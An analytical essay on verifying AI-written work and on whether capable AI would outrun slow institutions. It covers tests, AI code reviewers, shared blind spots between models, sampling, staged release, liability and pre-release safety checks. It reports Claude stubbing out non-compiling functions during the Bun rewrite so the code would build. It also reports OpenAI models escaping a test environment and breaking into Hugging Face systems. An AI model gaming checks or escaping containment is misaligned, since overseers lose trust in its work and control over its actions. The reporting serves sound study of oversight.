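An automated test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A test of a tax calculator might enter an income of $50,000 and check that the bill is $6,000. Once somebody has written the test, a computer can repeat it after every change for almost nothing, and reviewers no longer have to check that case. But the calculator could pass this test and still calculate the wrong bill for an income of $50,001.

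A formal proof can show that, for every input, a program meets its specification, which is an exact statement of what the program should do. Computers can check such proofs, as they already do in mathematics. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished one for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. It took roughly 20 person-years, which helps explain why most software has no proof. AI could greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, but people would still have to read the specification, just as they have to read the statement of a theorem. Few tasks outside software and mathematics have a specification; nobody can define precisely, for example, what makes a good hospital discharge letter.

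Passing tests are much weaker evidence that code works when the same AI wrote both the code and the tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten AI models series of 20 programming requests, each building on the last, and checked the results with hidden tests. The models submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. A model that misunderstands a request will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

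On average, the final program passed all the hidden tests in 51% of the series. This rose to 59% when the model was told by an outside message that a request had failed and had one chance to repair the work. The models repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that something was wrong, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. But with repairs, the model also broke something that had worked before in a larger share of the series.

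### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude at a time converted 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a list price of about $165,000. He thinks three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

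At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read the million new lines. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests are written in a language that Bun runs, so they worked on both versions. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, also rejects many of the memory mistakes that had caused problems in the old version, except in the roughly 4% of the code that is exempt from some of its rules. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every line without seeing the author's reasoning, and Sumner compared many passages of the old and new code by hand.

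The checks needed supervision too. When Claude had to make the code compile, it put empty stand-ins in place of some functions that didn't compile. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this, and made sure the tests were really running before merging the new version.

The tests still missed at least 19 features that the rewrite broke, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, Claude put a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of finished programs, so the feature worked in the developers' version but failed in the one users received.

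In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), asks why anyone should trust these tests to check a million lines of new code when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley goes too far in calling the new lines "unreviewed", but the point about the tests is sound. They can show only that the new program behaves correctly in the cases they cover. That is more useful for a translation than for a new product, because a translation should change as little as possible and developers can check the old program when they are unsure what the code should do. The tests also couldn't show whether the rewrite was worth the risk to Bun's users, so Sumner had to make that judgment.

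### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can look for problems that nobody has written a test for. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents search each pull request for bugs, try to rule out false alarms and rank the remaining findings. According to the company, the share of its own pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as wrong. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average.

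These are the maker's figures, and they don't include how many bugs the system misses. The reported error rate may also be too low, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it as wrong. A person still has to approve each pull request, so the system may make reviews better without making them much shorter. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a $20 review has to save 12 minutes to pay for itself, unless it catches an expensive bug.

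Independent studies of public projects have more mixed results. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by AI reviewers in 341 projects. Developers marked 73% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of those from the agent Cursor and 55% of those from OpenAI's Codex. "Resolved" means only that someone closed the discussion, perhaps without changing the code. Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions that developers had left open. In 112, the developers had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the AI's comment was incorrect. But in 114, the developers had accepted the advice without closing the discussion.

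Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68% of those that only people had commented on. Using keywords, they classified most of the automated comments on the abandoned pull requests as noise, and they suspect that this noise contributed to the low merge rate. It seems at least as likely that maintainers didn't comment on changes they never meant to merge.

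Unlike the previous two studies, Cuadron and Gupta could count the bugs that reviewers missed, because they had hidden tests. When they asked AI models whether finished code was correct, the models were right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. An AI reviewer can be useful for finding bugs without being reliable enough to certify that there are none, and a team needs that certification before it can drop the human reviewer.

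### Shared blind spots

A second AI reviewer helps less if it misses the same faults as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often this happens. If the two reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all faults, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The table applies the formula to a first reviewer that misses 10% of faults, using correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured:

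| Second reviewer | Correlation (ρ) | Share it misses | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Model from the same family | 0.36 | 10% | 4.2% |
| Model from another family | 0.26 | 10% | 3.3% |
| Less accurate model from another family | 0.26 | 15% | 4.3% |

A model from another family helps a little, but the benefit disappears if that model is somewhat less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 models that judged whether simple statements were true. Under one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false statements that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, it raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%.

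Adding many more models doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes contain as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote or better. People often disagree about such questions, so the figures may differ for code, where a test can show which answer is right.

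Better models may still miss each other's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were most correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a second model reviewing the first catches a smaller share of those that remain.

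Experiments with real review tasks suggest that a reviewer's skill matters as well as its independence. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that Claude had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's faulty programs and broke five that worked. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13.

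Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the models tend to miss the same errors. The measurements support a milder claim, that a second model does catch errors but fewer than its accuracy alone would suggest. A team choosing two checks would probably gain more from an AI reviewer and an independent set of tests than from two AI reviewers.

### Sorting by risk

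Reviewers can also save time by reading only the riskiest work. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them faulty, and software ranks the changes so that 40 of the faulty ones are among the top 200. If reviewers catch 70% of the faults in the changes they read, they find 35 by reading everything and 28 by reading only the top 200. The team saves four fifths of the review time but misses a fifth of the faults it would otherwise have caught. Reviewers may find more than 28, since people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

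AI-supported breast screening in Sweden followed this principle, sending only the riskiest mammograms to a second radiologist. Programmers have been slower to adopt it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, only 13% of those who answered questions about AI review used AI to decide which pull requests to look at first, although 25% used it to choose what to focus on within a pull request.

Sorting changes by risk requires a reliable sign of it, and obvious signs such as size can mislead. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. A rule that sent only large changes to a person would have let it through. The ranking should also account for how much harm a fault could do, since a mistake in a payment system matters more than one in a help page. Because nobody reads the changes ranked as low-risk, the team has to check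 some of them now and then to find out whether the ranking is right.

### Checking a random sample

Checking a random sample can show how common errors are without anyone reading all the work. Suppose AI sorts 100,000 customer complaints a month, and staff check 300 of them at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At two minutes each, the 300 checks take ten hours, while checking every complaint would take more than 3,300 hours. Even with ten million complaints, the sample would hardly need to be larger.

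An error rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 mistakes a month, and sampling corrects only the ones in the sample. The 1% limit also holds only if staff notice every error in the sample. If they notice 60%, the true rate could be as high as 1.7%.

Rare but disastrous mistakes are harder to catch by checking a sample. If one complaint in 10,000 is a report of a dangerous product that the AI wrongly files as spam, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. To be 95% confident that such mistakes are rarer than one in 10,000, the company would have to check about 30,000 complaints and find none.

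The result also holds only while conditions stay the same. A new version of the AI or a new kind of complaint can invalidate last month's sample, and small regular samples may take weeks to reveal the problem. If the error rate jumps to 2%, a weekly sample of 20 has only a one-in-three chance of including an error. The company should take another large sample after every important change, just as drug makers and software teams already repeat their tests after changes.

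### Limited release

A company can also release a new version to a few users first and watch for faults. If it starts with 10,000 of its million users, a fault that affects one user in 1,000 will affect about ten of them, and the company can withdraw the version before it reaches the other 990,000. Reviewers then don't have to predict every fault, because some will show up in use. But a fault that affects one user in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first group.

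Bun's rewrite reached users in this way, starting with an experimental release of the Rust version after the merge on 14 May. Prisma, which hosts customers' programs, tested the Rust version against failures it had met in the old one, then launched a trial service on it. Anthropic put the Rust version into its programming agent, Claude Code, in June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in an installed copy, when Bun still had no stable release in Rust. Writing the code took 11 days, but more than two months passed between the merge and the stable release. Not all of that delay was due to caution, because the team also spent the time adding features and fixing old bugs.

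Limited release works only if faults show up quickly and the company can undo the harm. It can withdraw a program that crashes, but it can't recover leaked private data or stolen money. The first users also bear the risk, so they should know they are part of a test.

### Evidence from the sender

Reviewers work faster when the author has already done some of the checking. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 40% of developers said that pull requests lacked evidence of adequate testing at least half the time. When asked to choose the two most helpful changes, developers most often picked asking authors to review their own work before submitting it (27%) and giving reviewers more information about what the author intended (26%). These are opinions, and nobody measured whether either change saved time overall. Some of the work moves from the reviewer to the author, which is still a gain if reviewers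 are scarcer than authors.

AI makes review harder because it can produce a convincing explanation for bad work as easily as for good work. Reviewers therefore need evidence that is hard to fake and quicker to check than the work itself. For a bug fix, the sender can supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. A computer can confirm both results in seconds, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the test checks for the right problem. In a report, a link from each figure to the exact passage that supports it similarly lets reviewers check the figure quickly.

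### Liability and insurance

Governments can let a firm act without approval and make it pay for any harm. The firm then decides how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose an AI-written document has a 1% chance of containing an error that costs the customer $2,000, so the average loss is $20. If a human check costs $30 and catches 70% of errors, it prevents $14 of harm on average. A firm that has to compensate its customers would skip the check and pay for the errors, which also lowers the total cost to the firm and its customers.

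The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 why relying on lawsuits to prevent harm can fail. A company with $1 million can't pay for $50 million of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Victims may also never sue, because they don't notice the harm or can't prove who caused it. Clients who get bad legal advice from an AI could easily be in that position.

Requiring firms to buy insurance deals with the first problem, since the insurer has the money. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring AI's results to become a valuable business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". But insurers set prices from records of past losses. New AI systems have few such records, and an update can make even those out of date. Insurers also depend on customers not all having accidents at once, but a single fault in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims on the same day.

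Insurance may also bring some review back. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, because an explosion would cost it money. An insurer of AI services would probably want to see test results and check samples of the work. That would still be much faster than having an official approve each item.

### Which work can go without a human check

Organizations can drop human review soonest where a computer can test the result, mistakes do little harm and someone can quickly undo them. Routine software updates with good tests meet all these conditions, as do many translations from one programming language to another. Product descriptions and complaint sorting are harder to test automatically, but checking a random sample is enough because each mistake does little harm. The AI reviewers of 2026 are good enough for most of these tasks, provided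 there are tests, a way to undo changes and a manager who is willing to stop reading every item.

Human review should stay longest where a single mistake can kill someone or lose a great deal of money, as with surgery plans and large payments. Checking a sample of cases reveals little about such rare errors, and AI reviewers that tend to miss the same errors can't yet rule them out. Prison sentences and asylum decisions also need a person, because people disagree about the right answer and no test can settle it. Those affected are also entitled to an explanation from someone with the authority to change the decision.

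A person can be responsible for a process without approving each result. The physician whose licence covers Utah's AI acne prescriptions will eventually review only a sample of ordinary cases. The responsible person has to choose the tests and the sample size, and must have the power to stop the system when results get worse. This work takes skill, but the time it takes doesn't grow in proportion to the AI's output.

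## Would much more capable AI get around slow institutions?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if it becomes much more capable, because they think most of what holds a technology back lies outside the technology itself. Scott Alexander and his co-authors disagree. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they predicted in 2025 that AI would begin to improve itself within two to ten years and then become capable enough to overcome most obstacles.

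### Barriers outside the technology

Organisations don't write down much of what they know. For example, a sales team may know which customers expect a phone call before a price rise, but not have put this in a manual. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers therefore have to find out what works by trying products in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. What they learn at one hospital may not help at the next, because hospitals are reluctant to share data and the law may forbid it.

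Trial and error is also slow wherever errors cause harm. A program that learned to book travel this way would leave people with useless tickets. Narayanan and Kapoor once listed about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail. Another possible reason is that newer methods were not much more accurate on these problems.

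Some useful knowledge doesn't exist yet. An AI system may suggest a promising drug or tax policy, but someone has to try it on people to learn whether it works. Societies limit such experiments, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should.

Laws and social norms change slowly too, and they can become stricter as a technology spreads. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new rules that halt trading after sudden price moves.

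*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that an AI system can't remove these barriers by improving its own design. But in a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. The thesis is also partly a recommendation, since they want many of the limits on AI to stay outside the AI systems themselves, and a government that disagreed could remove some of those limits.

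### AI that learns on the job

A new employee also arrives without the firm's unwritten knowledge, and picks it up in a few months by watching colleagues, asking questions and making small mistakes. If an AI system could learn the same way, the firm would need no special product and little reorganisation to use it, and could run a thousand copies once one had learned the job.

The AI Futures Project uses driving to make this argument. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, while self-driving cars took two decades. Alexander and co-authors think this is probably because people learn more from each experience, and they see no reason why AI should always learn less.

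This is a good reply to the argument from unwritten knowledge, which rests more on a weakness of today's AI than on a fixed feature of organisations. It is a weaker reply to the argument from costly errors, because learning a skill and proving it are different problems. A teenager gets a licence after a short test because examiners know how people who pass the test usually drive. Nobody has that experience with a new AI system, and any fault would be in every car that used it. Even if a system learned to drive in twenty hours, its developers would have to prove it was safe, which could take hundreds of millions of miles on the road.

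A hospital can put a new doctor to work within days because the doctor already has a licence and can be sued for mistakes. An AI system with the same skill would have no licence and could not be sued until the law changed.

AI could also do some of the reorganisation that slows the deployment of other technologies. It could map how work moves through a firm, write training material and connect old software to new. Sumner's eleven-day rewrite of Bun shows how fast the technical work can be. But in 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere to fit AI to their work. Reorganisation also means deciding who loses a job or a budget, and people will still disagree about that even with a better plan.

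Alexander and co-authors go further and suggest that AI companies could use superintelligent AI to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious, although it takes rapid self-improvement seriously. It points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward to before the constitution allows. Barriers like these would remain even if AI learned jobs as easily as people do.

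### New firms

Alexander and co-authors think Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions, when the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. While hospitals bought sepsis predictors through committees, 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures are a poor measure of risky use. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, and many of the other uses were routine, such as transcribing notes.

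Bold firms may matter more than bold individuals, because they can take customers from slow firms. *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Uber, which disregarded taxi laws. Uber began operating in New York in 2011, and by the summer of 2017 it provided more trips a day than the city's yellow taxis, whose number the city had limited since 1937. New York didn't cap the number of ride-hailing cars until 2018.

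Other newcomers took much longer. Minimills, which melt scrap steel in electric furnaces, needed about four decades to win roughly half of the American steel market. Part of that delay was technical, because they couldn't make good sheet steel until the late 1980s. The economists Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker found in 2015 that replacing older mills accounted for a third of the industry's productivity growth from 1963 to 2002. Competition from minimills also pushed the older producers to become more efficient, so newcomers can raise an industry's productivity without taking it over. Amazon opened in 1995, but online sales were only about 16% of American retail sales in 2024. AT&T remained dominant even though smaller rivals had automatic switches years before it did.

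New firms seem to win quickly when they need few of the old firms' assets and customers can switch easily. Uber needed only an app and drivers who already had cars, but a new hospital needs buildings, licences and contracts with insurers, however good its software is.

The early evidence on firms built around AI fits this pattern. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that startups received 63% of business spending on AI applications, up from 36% a year earlier. Chegg, which sold homework help to students, cut 45% of its staff in October 2025 and blamed AI and falling traffic from Google. Students could switch from Chegg to a chatbot in a minute. Official statistics don't separate firms built around AI from the rest, so it is hard to tell whether these firms are gaining on established banks, insurers or law firms. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in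 the claim because it sells AI, argues that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. If so, newcomers would have a large cost advantage.

### Competition and rules

Competition might also lead firms and governments to abandon rules that slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. They expect that if a person had to approve every action an AI system took, the approval would become a formality or a less careful competitor would win. They also note that companies in many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, once competed by neglecting safety. In their account, such races ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of accidents.

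However, regulation can come long after deployment. Steamboats had run on American rivers for more than 40 years, with many boiler explosions, before Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that regulation can work, but not the idea that it necessarily slows a technology's first deployment.

The history of self-driving cars supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case better. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had serious accidents and did not survive as independent competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to Waymo's success, but with so few companies to compare, luck and money could also explain much of it.

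Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that AI companies want the whole economy to use their systems so they can recover what they spend, but that court cases, compliance and old software hinder adoption, and "competitive pressures" don't remove these obstacles.

Alexander and co-authors expect AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $800 million with four AI companies. But rivalry with China hasn't stopped the US government from restricting American firms. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. Anthropic had already revoked access to two of its models because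 of a Commerce Department directive. Officials acted within weeks, without the long procedures that slow most approvals, but investors complained that they couldn't plan around case-by-case decisions.

### AI companies as a test

AI companies are close to a test case for what capable AI can achieve when it needs few outside approvals. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as they trust it, and their staff know the technology well.

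Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic admits that this figure exaggerates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company thinks was also somewhat too high.

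Even at Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck, and employees had more ideas and new tools than they could pursue. The company responded by having an AI reviewer read every proposed change. In a test on old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website. Anthropic could change its procedures without asking a regulator.

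Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed AI models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. An AI judge, given the outcome of the session, rated the suggestion from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in the test, better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models can often improve on a mistake, but researchers don't know during a project which of their decisions are mistakes.

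AI did better in a project with a clear measure of success. Two researchers spent a week on a problem in AI safety and closed 23% of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

OpenAI is in a similar position. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an AI "research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It counted 3.1 workdays by AI agents for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March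 2028, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to take over the whole research process (*Automating AI Research*, 2026).

Relying on people for some decisions wouldn't necessarily keep this research slow. If people kept only the decisions that once took 5% of the time, the research could still go up to twenty times faster under Amdahl's law, although a shortage of computing power might prevent that. But faster research doesn't give hospitals or courts more time to test new models, and developers have to check a more capable model more carefully before they release it.

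### Safety checks before release

A model that can find security flaws helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May 2026 that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption. A new model may therefore do harm years before most firms have reorganised to benefit from it, which gives developers a reason to hold it back.

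In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the harm it might do to society. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, no developer had delayed the general release of a major language model for that reason since GPT-2 in 2019. The fears about GPT-2 turned out to be exaggerated, but Mythos Preview has since found thousands of flaws, which suggests that the caution was better founded this time.

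OpenAI's Astra shows how long such a check can take. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, which its rules define by examples such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, after tightening security.

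In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was critical but judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

That was 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI didn't say when it would otherwise have released Astra, so the delay could be shorter or longer. The check was much quicker than a typical drug review, partly because the company was judging its own product. Users also have more to check, because when the new monitoring system pauses a task, it may ask them to review the agent's action before the task continues. OpenAI expects some of these interruptions to affect legitimate work.

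That August, OpenAI paused some work, while Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic has also said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

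By November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they had released. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

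The article relies on more than two dozen sources, so the worry is probably widespread, but it doesn't show how long any release has been delayed. A model can also go unreleased without having failed a safety check. Anthropic used a model it called "Model 2" heavily for its own work in August and had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell.

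Competition could weaken these limits. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that it might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI justified Astra's release by its safeguards, not by a rival's release, but a company that reviews its own models can also change the standards they must meet.

Outside assessors make it harder to get around slow institutions unnoticed. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months, while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and was selling its successor by mid-November, so a four-month assessment before every release would have slowed the company considerably.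 But the assessors' job is to investigate and publish, so they affect deployment only if the company, its customers or a regulator acts on their findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot gives them less than the "employee-level" access that Altman pledged in September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

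Kapoor and Narayanan don't want governments to rely on blocking releases, because rivals can match a leading model within months. They see voluntary testing before release as a milder measure that could give defenders time to prepare. On that view, a delay of a few weeks does little good unless people spend it repairing software.

### Growth when some tasks stay slow

Economists who expect very fast growth usually start from the idea that AI can let firms manufacture labour. The human workforce grows by around 1% a year at most, however rich a country becomes. But suppose a machine that does a worker's job costs $100,000 and earns $50,000 a year after expenses. If its owners spend all the earnings on more machines, the machine workforce grows by 50% a year. More AI researchers would also produce more ideas, which would make every machine more productive.

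In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, examined whether AI that can broadly replace human labour could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found such growth plausible but didn't think anyone should be highly confident about it. How strictly governments would regulate AI was one of the main uncertainties.

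Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, put the median time between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them at about three years. "Readily" means firms could profitably fit AI to the task with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. The forecast is therefore about when firms could use AI, and doesn't predict when slow firms would start using it.

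The weak-link formula that Jones and Tonetti use gives a rough estimate of how many tasks would have to stay slow to keep growth moderate. Suppose that within 20 years AI makes every task it can do practically free, while people do the rest no faster than today. The table shows what share of GDP the slow tasks would have to account for at the start to keep the extra growth below three percentage points a year, or total growth below about 5% if ordinary growth is 2%.

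| How easily other tasks make up for the slow ones (σ) | If displaced workers don't move to slow tasks | If they all move and do them equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 74% |
| 0.75 | 82% | 86% |

The second column matters because automation frees people to do the tasks machines can't. If slow tasks make up a quarter of the economy and everyone moves to them, four times as many people will do them. But an accountant can't become a surgeon in a few months, so the answer probably lies between the two columns.

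Protecting a few professions would not be enough to keep growth moderate. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, at least a quarter of the economy would have to stay at human speed. But if AI took over only cognitive work, which they put at about a third of GDP, the remaining two thirds would be enough to meet the thresholds in both columns. Growth may therefore depend more on whether robots learn to do physical work than on how quickly regulators decide.

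The calculation leaves out faster research, which could also speed up the slow tasks. It also uses one average for the whole economy. Where the law requires a signature, no amount of other work can replace it, so a task that costs very little can slow down a whole field. Output in that field can grow only as fast as the number of people who are allowed to sign, unless the law lets each signature cover more work.
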